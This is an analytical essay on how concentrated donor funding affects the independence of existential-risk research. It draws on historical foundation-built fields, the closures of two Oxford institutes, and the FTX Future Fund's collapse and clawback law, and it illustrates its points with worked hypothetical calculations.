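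Even a slight fear of losing a grant can keep a researcher from publishing criticism. If their next grant is worth $200,000 and they think publishing would reduce their chance of getting it by five percentage points, they can expect to lose $10,000 by doing so. A correct criticism benefits the whole field, but the researcher receives only a small part of that benefit.

People also stay silent for reasons that have nothing to do with donors. Cremer tried and failed to persuade others to talk to journalists about effective altruism. She suggested that they declined because sources have little control over how reporters use their quotes, interviews take a lot of time for little effect, and critics then have to deal with arguments on the forum. Researchers who asked only whether people had withheld criticism would count all of them as victims of a chilling effect.

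### Measuring fear with a list experiment

No one seems to have surveyed existential-risk researchers about whether fear for their funding has made them withhold criticism. They might not answer a direct question honestly, because in a small field a few details about someone's job can identify them. Social scientists handle this problem with list experiments, which let people answer without revealing whether a sensitive statement is true of them.

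Researchers would divide the participants into two groups at random. The first group would see four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed a paper this year", and report only how many they agreed with. The second would see the same four plus "I have withheld criticism for fear of losing funding". If the first group agreed with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, the extra statement must account for the difference:

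2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3

About 30% of participants would therefore have withheld criticism, though nobody could tell which ones. A person who answers "three" might have agreed with three harmless statements or with two and the sensitive one. Anyone who agrees with all five reveals their answer to the sensitive one, so the harmless statements should be a set that few people would accept in full. The method also works only if adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people judge the other four.

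This privacy makes the result much less precise. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1 and there are 200 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1. An estimate of 30% would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 50%. Asking the same 400 people directly would give a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, if they told the truth. Reducing the list experiment's margin to ten points would require about 770 people in each group, which may be more than the field can supply.

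Even an accurate figure of 30% would not show that concentrated funding was the cause. Researchers in fields with many funders, and employees almost everywhere, sometimes keep quiet to protect their income. A better study would compare people who rely on one donor with people who have several, but splitting the 400 participants evenly between the two groups would leave a margin of error of about 39 percentage points on the difference, so the study could easily miss a large effect. It would probably have to combine a list experiment with a direct anonymous question, which gives a more precise estimate but is easier to answer dishonestly.

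A survey also wouldn't show whether the fear was justified. A funder could test this by adapting the experiment suggested for MATS, varying only whether the applicant had published a criticism of the funder. If the critics did as well as the other applicants, the funder could publish the result, and grantees would have a better reason to believe its promises.

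## Academic fields built by foundations

Researchers have less reason to fear offending a donor once their field has permanent university posts and several other funders. It is too early to tell whether existential-risk research will reach that point, but foundations have built academic fields before. Molecular biology, demography, and law and economics all relied heavily on a few American donors in their early years, and all three later stopped depending on them. The fields differed in how soon researchers could question what the donors wanted.

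### Molecular biology and the Rockefeller Foundation

Warren Weaver, a mathematics professor from Wisconsin, ran the Rockefeller Foundation's programme in experimental biology from 1933 to 1951. The foundation had already supported the physical sciences for more than a decade, and Weaver encouraged biologists to work with chemists, mathematicians and medical researchers. In 1938 he began calling the work "molecular biology", and scientists quickly adopted the name, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center.

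Historians disagree about how much Weaver did to create molecular biology. *The management of science* (Kohler, 1976) described him as a "manager of science", a new kind of official who made policy for research on a national scale. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, goes much further and credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field". Pnina Abir-Am challenged the standard view in 1982. She accepted that the foundation had sped up biologists' turn towards molecules, but she did not think it had directly helped to give molecular biology its identity as a discipline.

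Weaver's choice of name doesn't settle the dispute, because he was describing work that scientists had already been doing with his grants for five years. The two sides also mean different things by creating a field. A donor can speed up research by paying for equipment and salaries without deciding which problems interest the researchers. If Abir-Am is right, molecular biologists had largely formed their own idea of the subject, so they had less to become independent of.

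Researchers in these fields also found other funders. Max Perutz had little security when he began studying proteins at Cambridge, and a Rockefeller grant paid him from 1939. In 1947 the Medical Research Council, a British government body, gave him a unit, where Francis Crick and James Watson worked out the structure of DNA six years later. Abir-Am (2010), in *The Rockefeller Foundation and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy*, contrasts the foundation's "solitary splendor" between the wars with its "me too" agenda in the 1950s.

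Researchers funded by the Rockefeller Foundation could still prove one another wrong. Dorothy Wrinch, a mathematician with a Rockefeller grant, proposed in the 1930s that proteins form closed cages. Linus Pauling, whose laboratory also received Rockefeller money, published a rebuttal with Carl Niemann in 1939. Chemists could check the theory against measurements, and the foundation had no obvious reason to prefer one structure over another.

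### Demography and the control of fertility

Donors to population research had a much more definite aim. By the mid-twentieth century, many American philanthropists, businessmen and diplomats saw rapid population growth abroad as a threat to their country's economic power and security. John D. Rockefeller 3rd founded the Population Council in 1952, and the Ford Foundation soon became one of its main backers. The Council, the Ford Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for university population centres and for students from poor countries to train as demographers.

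These donors also wanted birth rates to fall, which affected what demographers studied. Many surveys asked women how many children they wanted and whether they knew about contraception. The answers helped officials plan and argue for family-planning programmes, but revealed much less about why a poor family might want six children, perhaps to work on the farm or support the parents in old age.

Some of the strongest criticism came from people the donors had helped to train. Paul Demeny took his doctorate at Princeton, where one of his mentors was Frank Notestein, who later became president of the Population Council. He then worked at Princeton's Office of Population Research, according to Academia Europaea's *Paul Demeny*. In *Social science and population policy* (1988), Demeny argued that research on poor countries had come to serve the short-term needs of family-planning programmes and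 left little room to question the policy itself. The Population Council published the paper 36 years after its own founding, which suggests that by then it tolerated deep criticism, at least from a senior colleague.

In 1967, Kingsley Davis, a professor at Berkeley, argued that family planning would not stop population growth because it only helped couples have the number of children they already wanted. He wanted stronger measures to limit births. His permanent chair made it easier for him to attack a policy that most of his field's funders supported.

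Demographers could also test the donors' assumptions. In the 1950s Harvard researchers, partly with Rockefeller money, offered contraceptives to families in some villages in the Punjab and compared birth rates there with those in similar villages. The programme made little difference, but donors expanded family planning in the 1960s anyway. They could reasonably argue that the villagers had been offered poor methods and that the pill had since become available. A later experiment in Matlab, Bangladesh, did reduce births. Such tests limit what funders do only if someone decides beforehand which results would count as failure.

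Public agencies eventually supplied most of the money for international demographic research in the United States. This diversified funders' aims less than a concentration index would suggest, because one of those agencies, the US Agency for International Development, was itself a leading supporter of family planning. A demographer who switched from Ford money to the agency's had a new funder with much the same aim. Donors also lost interest. In 1992 the demographer Geoffrey McNicoll complained that funders had turned away from population, first to child health and then to rainforests.

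### Law and economics and the training of judges

Researchers in law and economics use economists' methods to study legal questions, such as how large a fine must be to deter a crime. *As if the Last 30 Years Never Happened* (Naidu and Ash, 2018) traces the field's origins to conservative foundations and political entrepreneurs. The most important of these donors was the John M. Olin Foundation, built on a chemicals and ammunition fortune. The political scientist Steven Teles describes in his history of the conservative legal movement how the foundation paid for law and economics programmes at leading American law schools.

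Conservative donors also supported economics courses for judges. The legal scholar Henry Manne's Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught them for about two weeks, and almost half of federal judges attended between 1976 and 1999. Naidu and Ash consider this training more influential than the movement's famous academics.

In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) measured the course's effect using every published opinion of the federal appeals courts and a million criminal sentences from the district courts. They compared each judge's decisions before and after the course. Suppose a judge ruled against regulators in 40% of cases before attending and 50% afterwards, while the figure for judges who had not yet attended rose from 40% to 44%. The estimated effect would be 10 − 4 = 6 percentage points, because the judge would probably have moved four points without the course.

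This design accounts for the possibility that conservative judges were more likely to sign up, since a judge's fixed beliefs are the same before and after the course. It would still mislead if judges enrolled just as they were becoming more conservative. Ash and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the results, because the course was popular with judges from all backgrounds, it was often full, and places were first-come, first-served. The findings also held after adjusting for characteristics that predicted when a judge would attend.

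After the course, judges used more economic language and made more conservative decisions in economic cases. They ruled against regulatory agencies more often, favoured weaker enforcement of competition law, and imposed more and longer prison sentences. In a 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues estimated that sentences were 20%, or 10 months, longer. That estimate is less secure than the main findings because it covers the period after *United States v. Booker*, a 2005 Supreme Court decision that gave judges more discretion. The judges in the study had already taken the course by then, so the estimate could not have come from a simple comparison of the same judge before and after training.

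According to the draft, judges also began to use more economic language in their opinions after sitting with colleagues who had attended the course. A donor could therefore influence people who had never taken the course and might not have known who paid for it.

The Olin Foundation closed in 2005, as its founder had wanted, but many of the professors it had helped law schools hire had tenure. Later scholars also used the field's methods for their own purposes, though too late to change the decisions that Manne's students had made. Naidu and Ash want to update law and economics with newer economic research, and the study of judges uses economists' statistical tools to examine one of the movement's own projects.

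### Growth without independence

Open Philanthropy studied some of this history while it was building up existential-risk research. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) examined cases including bioethics, geriatrics, environmentalism and the conservative legal movement, drawing on Teles for the last. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he reported that donors had already tried most of the obvious ways to build a research field, such as fellowships, conferences, courses, centres and professorships, and that these often worked.

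Muehlhauser mainly asked how fields grow, and he investigated some cases, including the conservative legal movement, less thoroughly than others. He included cryonics and molecular nanotechnology as examples of failure, which makes his conclusion more credible than one drawn only from successes. But a method that builds a field can also leave it dependent on its donors. Demography gained centres and students from donors' money, but Demeny still thought the field's questions were too narrow.

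Professorships probably protect independence more than the other methods on Muehlhauser's list, because they usually outlast the grant. If funders renew 90% of three-year research contracts, someone who needs nine renewals for a 30-year career has only about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting them all, and has to think about the next decision throughout. A tenured professor may still need grants for staff, but losing a grant does not end their career.

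Additional funders help most when their goals differ from the founding donor's, as the Medical Research Council's did and the US Agency for International Development's largely did not. Students help when they are free to use what they have learned to challenge their teachers' conclusions. Tests may matter most, because they let Pauling discredit a fellow grantee's theory without waiting for the foundation to change its mind. Existential-risk researchers can test a safety technique for current AI systems this way, but not a claim about the chance of extinction this century.

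### Two closures at Oxford

None of the three histories includes a case like FHI's, in which a university stopped a centre from taking a donor's money. Having a variety of funders did not help FHI once the philosophy faculty had frozen its fundraising and hiring. A freeze can shrink an institute quickly if its staff are on short contracts. For example, if a quarter of a 40-person team left each year and nobody could replace them, 17 would remain after three years. The faculty could then close the institute by letting the last contracts expire.

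Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that the faculty has not publicly explained the freeze and that it took 308 emails to release one small grant. A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly reviews how it organises research and that academics elsewhere in the university would probably continue the institute's work. Without the faculty's reasons, we cannot tell whether it was protecting academic standards or obstructing good research. Both are possible, because the Future of Humanity Institute had tried to shield its staff from ordinary academic pressures, which can include both useful scrutiny and paperwork.

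A host institution that can refuse a donor also gives its researchers some protection from that donor's influence. The field survived the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute because the institute's former staff and their ideas spread to other universities, AI companies, government agencies and nonprofits.

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute operated from 2018 to July 2025. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good, including whether reducing existential risk should be a priority. Open Philanthropy recommended £2.065 million for its running costs, followed by two more grants totalling £2.395 million. The institute gave no reason for closing in its final statement. Its former director, Eva Vivalt, had written that money was less plentiful than before, but also that Open Philanthropy was not the only funder and that its website made the institute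 look more dependent than it was.

The Global Priorities Institute's publications are some of the best evidence that donor-funded researchers can reach conclusions their donors might not like. David Thorstad, one of its philosophers, wrote *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* and *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, and challenged the claim that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value. In another paper listed by the institute, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. Peer-reviewed journals published several of Thorstad's papers, so his career did not depend only on the opinions of people who shared his funder.

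Many of the institute's trainees also moved to institutions with other sources of funding. The institute lists 14 placements from its predoctoral programme in economics, at universities including Chicago, MIT, the London School of Economics and Zurich. Open Philanthropy will have little say in whether those economists continue this research, criticise it or abandon it.

### Cambridge's attempt to become permanent

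The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is still open, within Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. It sought public money early on, but reported that its bid to the European Research Council, though highly ranked, failed in the final round. Private sponsors paid for workshops and further grant applications.

Even the CSER director's post has depended on a donor. According to Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), the record of a $1 million grant, the institute's support let CSER fund a five-year directorship. Matthew Connelly, a historian who had written a critical account of the population-control movement, took the job in July 2023. By late 2024 he was leaving for a senior position at Columbia University.

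Cambridge advertised for a replacement director on a one-year contract. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Director (Fixed term)*, the year would give time to argue for a permanent directorship, "conditional on the success" of a new master's degree in global risk and resilience. S.M. Amadae became director in March 2025. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* describes her as a tenured political scientist at Helsinki. Vivalt also ran the Oxford institute while on leave from a post at Toronto. A post elsewhere gives a director some security but doesn't protect junior staff.

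The degree could reduce the centre's dependence on donors because students pay fees. If an assistant professor cost £70,000 a year, including pension and employer taxes, and the university passed on £7,000 per student, ten students would fund one post, whatever a donor thought of the professor's research. The university would gain influence instead, since the post would depend on recruiting students every year. Students also pay to learn about a range of risks and methods, and may have little interest in the founders' original aims.

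This teaching had not yet led to secure jobs at Cambridge when the course began. In *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)* (2024), the University of Cambridge advertised two fixed-term posts to lead what it called the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. The first students were due in October 2025. That December, the university advertised another fixed-term assistant professorship and described the course as "popular" (University of Cambridge, 2025).

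## Cryptocurrency fortunes and the collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Cambridge's centre had been seeking lasting funding for more than a decade when the university advertised those posts. In less than nine months of 2022, the FTX Future Fund opened, became one of the largest donors in existential-risk research, and collapsed. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. A jury later convicted him of fraud.

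### What the fund supported

*Announcing the Future Fund* named Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh as donors to the fund's parent, the FTX Foundation. If they had given equal amounts, the foundation would have had four effective funders. But all four had made their money at FTX or Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, so none could keep giving if those companies failed.

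The fund's staff gave people three weeks to answer an open call, received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69. By the end of June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and it expected to make another $25 million soon. Effective altruism received $34 million, biological risks and recovery from catastrophe $30 million, and AI $20 million. Some of the money was invested rather than donated, including $1 million in Manifold Markets, a platform where people bet play money on future events.

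Nearly half of the awards were for less than $50,000 and together came to only $2 million. The 41 largest came to $109 million, or 83% of the total. Howcroft (2023) calculated in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that university projects had won more than $13 million, a modest share, and found at least 20 researchers with grants of over $100,000 each.

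Two of the largest grants went to organisations with close ties to the people running the fund. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that Longview Philanthropy, which listed William MacAskill and the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, as advisers, received $15 million. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement MacAskill co-founded, received $13.9 million. But the fund also put up $100,000 in prize money for the 2022 criticism contest in which a pseudonymous entrant warned about cryptocurrency billionaires.

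Some grantees welcomed the fund as an alternative to Open Philanthropy. In a comment on the staff's resignation statement, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure wrote that he took FTX money partly because he expected it to leave Lightcone freer to pursue its own aims. He thought Bankman-Fried was dishonest, but considered it acceptable to take money from people with bad values if they give it openly and willingly. He was more cautious about long-term ties, and encouraged Lightcone to borrow from a different funder when it bought property.

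Habryka added that almost everyone who had told him of concerns about Bankman-Fried seemed afraid of retribution. None of them expected large-scale fraud, he wrote, so they might not have prevented it by speaking up. But if they had spoken up, donors and grantees could have learned sooner that former colleagues distrusted him. Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, later hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known about the fraud, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*.

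### Awarded, promised and paid

The fund said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. Grantees received less than that, because the total could include unaccepted offers and promised instalments as well as money already paid.

Our World in Data, a research group that publishes statistics on global problems, was listed as a grantee of the fund for $7.5 million. Its founder, Max Roser, told Kahn that the group's trustees had declined the offer after making checks and that the group never received any money. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had accepted a $158,000 grant and started his degree in October, but the money had not arrived when FTX failed. In *Crypto company's collapse strands scientists*, Service (2022) could not establish how much of the $132 million awarded by June had been paid out.

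On 10 November, Beckstead and four colleagues resigned. They wrote that they could no longer process grants, had "fundamental questions" about the honesty of the business that supplied the money, and thought the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

### How clawback works

When a company goes bankrupt, a court-supervised estate gathers what is left and divides it among the company's creditors. The estate can also sue to recover some of what the company paid out before it failed. This clawback is meant to stop a few recipients from keeping money at the expense of everyone else with a claim. An FTX grantee's legal risk depended on when the money had arrived, which company or foundation had sent it, and what FTX had received in return.

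American law lets an estate challenge payments from the 90 days before the filing, which for FTX meant payments from 13 August 2022 onwards. These are called preferences, because the company may have favoured some creditors over others as it ran out of money. According to Sterlington's *Can FTX Clawback Customer Withdrawals as Voidable Preferences?*, the estate has to show five things:

- The money belonged to the bankrupt company.
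- The payment settled a debt that the company already owed.
- The company was insolvent at the time.
- It paid within the 90 days.
- The recipient got more than they would have received if the company had been liquidated without making the payment.

A grant does not fit this list very well because a gift repays no debt, though a signed promise to give may create one. Lawyers gave the grantees who consulted them very different estimates of how likely such a claim was to succeed.

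An estate can reach further back by claiming that a payment was a fraudulent transfer. Federal law covers the two years before the filing, and many state laws cover four years or more. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so every payment it made fell within the two years. Despite the name, the recipient need not have done anything wrong. The estate can win by proving either that the company paid in order to cheat its creditors or that the company was insolvent and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in exchange. A donor usually gets little or nothing in return, so in many cases the argument would have been about when FTX became insolvent.

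Good faith protects a recipient against a fraudulent-transfer claim only up to the value of what they gave in return. A printer who honestly sells $5,000 worth of leaflets to an insolvent company can generally keep the $5,000. A philosopher who honestly accepts a $50,000 grant from the company has given it nothing comparable, though a lawyer might argue that the promised research was worth something to it. Congress has protected many donations to charities from these claims, but only donations from individuals.

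In a hypothetical case, a researcher wins $150,000 from an insolvent company, which pays $60,000 in June and $40,000 in September. The company files for bankruptcy in November, so the last $50,000, due in December, never comes. A preference claim could cover only the $40,000 from September, while a fraudulent-transfer claim could cover the full $100,000 paid. If the researcher has already paid an assistant $30,000 in wages, the assistant can keep the money because they worked for it in good faith, but the estate can still demand the whole $100,000 from the researcher.

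Grantees also had to work out which entity had paid them. FTX declined to tell Howcroft whether the FTX Foundation was part of the bankruptcy. If a foundation outside the proceedings had made the grant, the estate would first have had to challenge FTX's payment to the foundation and then pursue the grantee as a later recipient.

The FTX estate had two years after the bankruptcy filing to bring claims. Molly (2024), in *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired*, told grantees that this period had ended in November 2024. A researcher who had spent a grant in good faith could therefore have worried for two years about having to repay it, even if the estate never wrote to them.

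### What grantees did

In February 2023 the estate asked politicians and other recipients of FTX money to return it by the end of the month. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen people with Future Fund grants of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. By April none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to "sit tight".

The estate's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. *FTX examiner report*, a forum post, quotes the court-appointed examiner's finding that they had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing anyone. The lawyers decided that the smallest gifts would cost more to recover than they were worth, but the post mentions many grantees who had received less than $50,000 and still got letters asking for the money back.

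The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, announced soon after the collapse that it would return its $1.25 million FTX grant because it believed the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) says the decision was easy for the center, which had spent little of the grant and had other supporters ready to fill the gap. ARC set the money aside and had returned it by 2024, minus legal and administrative costs. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* records a $1.25 million grant to ARC in November 2022. It does not describe this grant as a replacement for the FTX money, but the matching amount and the date make that likely.

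Universities could usually afford to return the money. Reevely's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K* (2023) examined three grants to Canadian universities. The largest was $492,119, which the University of Toronto was returning. It had gone to a platform for forecasting the results of social programmes, co-led by Eva Vivalt, who later ran Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The other two universities did not say what they would do. Stanford promised to return more than $5.5 million, most of which had been given for work on pandemics, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*. The Topos Institute, a mathematical research group, declined $30,000 that the fund had awarded it in August 2022 for a research retreat (*Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation*, 2022).

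Effective Ventures made the largest known repayment by an organisation in the field. Its two charities paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. If the examiner's $70 million includes this settlement, Effective Ventures supplied 38% of it. *Charity Inquiry*, a report by Britain's Charity Commission, found that the UK trustees had ringfenced the FTX money and acted "diligently and quickly". The regulator put the UK charity's repayment at $4,246,503. This figure agrees with the total Effective Ventures announced if the American charity paid the other $22.54 million, although *habryka's quick takes* said the two seemed to conflict.

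The settlement also led Effective Ventures to break itself up. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and several other projects had shared its legal identity, which made them easier to start but exposed them to its legal troubles after the collapse. Effective Ventures announced that it would turn them into independent organisations with their own boards.

The estate's relations with the Center for AI Safety were less friendly. In October 2023 the estate asked the court to let it subpoena the center about at least $6.5 million the center had received in 2022 (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information*, 2023). The payments ran from May to September, so some may have fallen within the 90 days. According to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*, the estate complained that the center had not answered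 its requests to account for the money voluntarily, although the two sides had spoken by phone and exchanged emails. The subpoena request does not show that the center did anything wrong.

Individuals had to settle the moral question without a board or a legal department. In the blog post *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, someone with $6,000 of unspent FTX money concluded that they could not keep it because it came from theft. They thought they should give it to the victims through the estate or donate it elsewhere. The case for repayment may look weaker in hindsight, because in 2024 a court approved a plan to repay most FTX customers in full at November 2022 prices. Grantees who decided in the first few months could not have known that. Many also felt that they should not keep the proceeds of fraud, whatever other assets the estate recovered.

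### How long a grantee could last

In a hypothetical example, a research group spends $2 million a year, gets 60% of it from one donor and holds $1 million in reserve. If that donor goes bankrupt, the group still receives $800,000 a year from others. It is then short by $1.2 million a year, or $100,000 a month, so its reserve lasts ten months. If it has to set aside $300,000 in case it must return past grants to the bankruptcy estate, the remaining $700,000 lasts seven months.

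The group can cut its spending, but the remaining donors may also have less to give.

| What else changes | Monthly shortfall | Months with the full reserve | Months with $300,000 set aside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $100,000 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| Other donors give a quarter less | $116,667 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| The group cuts spending by a quarter | $58,333 | 17.1 | 12.0 |
| Both | $75,000 | 13.3 | 9.3 |

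Quickly cutting spending by 25% more than makes up for the money set aside. But most of a research group's spending is on salaries, so such a cut probably means losing a quarter of the staff within weeks. The table's figures also apply only if the group may spend its reserve as it likes. If half of the $1 million is a grant for a particular project, the money will run out much sooner than the table shows.

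Kettnaker had no financial reserve. His fees were about £27,000 a year, and his college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find another funder. He did not find one, asked the university to hold his place and left the next day.

### A higher bar at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and effective altruism community-building within days of the first news about FTX. It expected the pause to last about a month, promised to honour existing grants, and kept considering urgent requests. It also warned that it would have to raise its standards for grants. FTX's grantees would now compete for its money, the community applying for grants had grown, and its own capital had fallen over the year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped.

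The collapse of the FTX Future Fund also hurt people who had never applied to it, because they faced more competition for other funders' grants. In a hypothetical case, a funder receives 100 equally good proposals a year and can afford 50. If a second funder fails and 50 more proposals arrive, the first can accept 33% of proposals instead of 50%. If its own budget also shrinks by a fifth that year, it can accept only 27%.

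Open Philanthropy also opened a short application form for FTX grantees in its own areas of interest, including those who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors. It promised to consider the benefits of stability, but judged these grantees by the same standard as other applicants and expected it might turn down a sizeable fraction. It would not promise to cover future clawbacks. A guarantee might have made matters worse, since an estate is more likely to sue a student for $50,000 if it knows a billionaire's foundation will pay. Five months later, someone asked on the forum how many grants the scheme had made, and apparently got no reply.

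Commenters disagreed about how many of the Future Fund's projects deserved rescuing. One argued that Open Philanthropy should temporarily spend more, since good projects had become cheap to save. Another replied that the Future Fund's approval did not prove a project was worth funding, and suggested giving people at the weakest projects three months of funding to help them move on. The second commenter had a point, because the fund had described its first year as a test of new ways of giving and expected some grants to look poor in retrospect. But a sudden closure is a bad way to select projects. This one hit projects whose next instalment was due in December, regardless of their quality, and spared those already paid in full.

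Grantees that survived often did so by relying more on the remaining donor, Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Research Center received $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy within weeks of FTX's failure, and the Center for AI Safety received a grant the following April. Funding would have become more concentrated even if Open Philanthropy had supported none of them. Nobody knows how much the Future Fund had paid, but as a hypothetical example, if three funders supply 60%, 30% and 10% of a field's money, the effective number of funders is 2.2. If the 30% funder leaves and the other two give the same amounts as before, that number falls to 1.3.

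Moskovitz, the remaining donor, was also angry. He tweeted that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or offered "convenient rationalization" for it. Researchers who wanted to replace an FTX grant therefore became more dependent on a donor who had just publicly criticised their movement, and who later stopped funding several topics that some of them studied.

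### Research that never happened

The collapse interrupted Kettnaker's thesis in the philosophy of computer science and an unknown number of other research projects. An anonymous grantee told Howcroft that hundreds of students might have received between $10,000 and $50,000, but was guessing from the size of online groups. Some projects will have found money elsewhere, and others might have failed even with the grant.

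A researcher could better estimate how many projects the missing money stopped by contacting every grantee listed on archived copies of the fund's website and asking how much of their money had arrived by 10 November. The researcher could then compare people who were fully paid in October with people whose payment was due in late November. The two groups should otherwise be alike, since nobody set a payment date with the collapse in mind. If 80% of the first group finished their projects and 50% of the second did, the missing money probably stopped about 30% of the unpaid projects.

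Even that study would omit people who gave up before applying anywhere, because no archive recorded their decisions. In early 2023, for example, a biologist considering a move into pandemic prevention would have seen grantees in financial trouble, a pause at the field's main funder and an upcoming fraud trial, and might have decided against it.

### Tokens as gifts

Bankman-Fried was the largest cryptocurrency donor to take an interest in existential risk, but not the first. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute Shiba Inu coins worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper. The token began as a joke, and its anonymous creator had sent Buterin about half of all the coins in existence as a publicity stunt.

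That paper figure is the nominal value, the number of tokens multiplied by the latest market price. The latest price may come from a sale of a few hundred dollars' worth, and a seller with a large share of all the tokens drives it down with every sale. On many automated exchanges the effect follows a simple formula. The exchange keeps a pool of T tokens and D dollars, sets the price at D ÷ T, and adjusts it so that T × D stays constant. Ignoring fees, someone who sells q tokens to the pool receives

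D × q ÷ (T + q)

For an invented pool of one billion tokens and $10 million, the starting price is one cent.

| Tokens sold | Nominal value | Proceeds | Share of nominal value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | $1 million | $0.91 million | 91% |
| 1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | 50% |
| 4 billion | $40 million | $8 million | 20% |

A charity can raise more by selling donated cryptocurrency slowly, through several exchanges, so that new buyers have time to arrive, but it then risks the price collapsing before it finishes. Even a tenth of the nominal value of Buterin's gift would have been far more than the $10 million Elon Musk gave the institute in 2015.

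Buterin's gift posed less risk to the institute's independence than Bankman-Fried's promises did to that of his grantees. Buterin gave the tokens outright, so once the institute had sold them, it could keep the money even if their price fell or his opinions changed.

Jaan Tallinn tied his giving to the price of ether, Ethereum's currency. In 2020 he pledged to fund grants in each year from 2021 to 2024 worth at least 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year. If the low was $1,000, he had to fund at least $20 million in grants. Using the lowest price kept the pledge affordable for him and prevented a brief boom from raising grantees' hopes, but grantees still could not know the minimum until the year was over.

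Ben Delo, a co-founder of the trading platform BitMEX, pledged to give away much of his wealth and donated several times to effective altruist causes. American prosecutors charged him in October 2020 with failing to guard against money laundering. He pleaded guilty in 2022 and agreed to pay a $10 million fine, though President Trump later pardoned him. Kerry Vaughan, a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who had broken with the movement, claimed that MacAskill stopped mentioning Delo as a donor after the charges but went on promoting Bankman-Fried. Kahn reports the claim without confirming it. Delo's case was much less serious than Bankman-Fried's, but it had shown grantees two years before FTX failed that a cryptocurrency donor could run into legal trouble with little warning.

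### From a pledge to a salary

Before a researcher can spend pledged money, the donor has to sell assets, and may not be free to. Founders often hold shares or tokens that they have agreed not to sell for several years, and a large sale can alarm other investors. The money then usually goes into a foundation or a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends gifts to charities. American law requires most private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their investments each year, but donor-advised funds have no such minimum, so money can stay in one indefinitely.

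Limits on sales, falling prices, selling costs and payout rules can make grants much smaller than the original pledge. For example, a donor might promise $100 million in tokens and be able to sell a quarter of them each year. If the price halves before the first sale and selling costs 10% of the proceeds, the first year's sales raise $25 million × 0.5 × 0.9 = $11.25 million. If the donor's foundation treats this as an endowment and pays out 5%, grantees receive $562,500 that year, though newspapers may still report a $100 million gift.

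A foundation can use its spending rule to protect grantees from price swings. If its assets fell from $100 million to $40 million, a foundation that pays out 5% of their current value each year would cut its grants from $5 million to $2 million. If it instead paid 5% of their average value over three years, and they had been worth $100 million in both earlier years, it would pay $4 million. Grantees would have more time to adjust, though the foundation would use up its remaining assets faster. The Future Fund could not have done this, because it depended on continuing payments from businesses that turned out to be insolvent.

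### Donors who lose money together

A research group with two large donors seems much safer than a group with one. If each donor has a 10% chance of stopping in a given year and their troubles are unrelated, the chance that both stop is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If both hold the same token and stop only when its price crashes, the chance is the full 10%. In between, for two donors who each stop with probability p, the chance of losing both is

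p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where r is the correlation between the two events, from 0 for unrelated donors to 1 for donors who always stop together. With p at 10% and r at 0.5, the chance is 5.5%, more than five times as high as for unrelated donors.

Cryptocurrencies and technology shares both fell sharply in 2022. FTX's customers lost confidence and tried to withdraw money that it did not have. Open Philanthropy's problem was very different, since Moskovitz and Tuna had only lost some of their wealth on paper, but it still had less capital than a year earlier. The fall in both markets therefore weakened the field's strongest donor just as its second-strongest failed and hundreds of FTX's grantees needed help.

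Charities can add to the risk by holding cryptocurrency themselves. The American arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism held $1.6 million in cryptocurrency at the end of 2020, and its British arm had named the "loss of major donors" as a significant risk in its official filings. If a charity keeps donated tokens instead of selling them, its reserves fall in value at the same time as its donors' fortunes.

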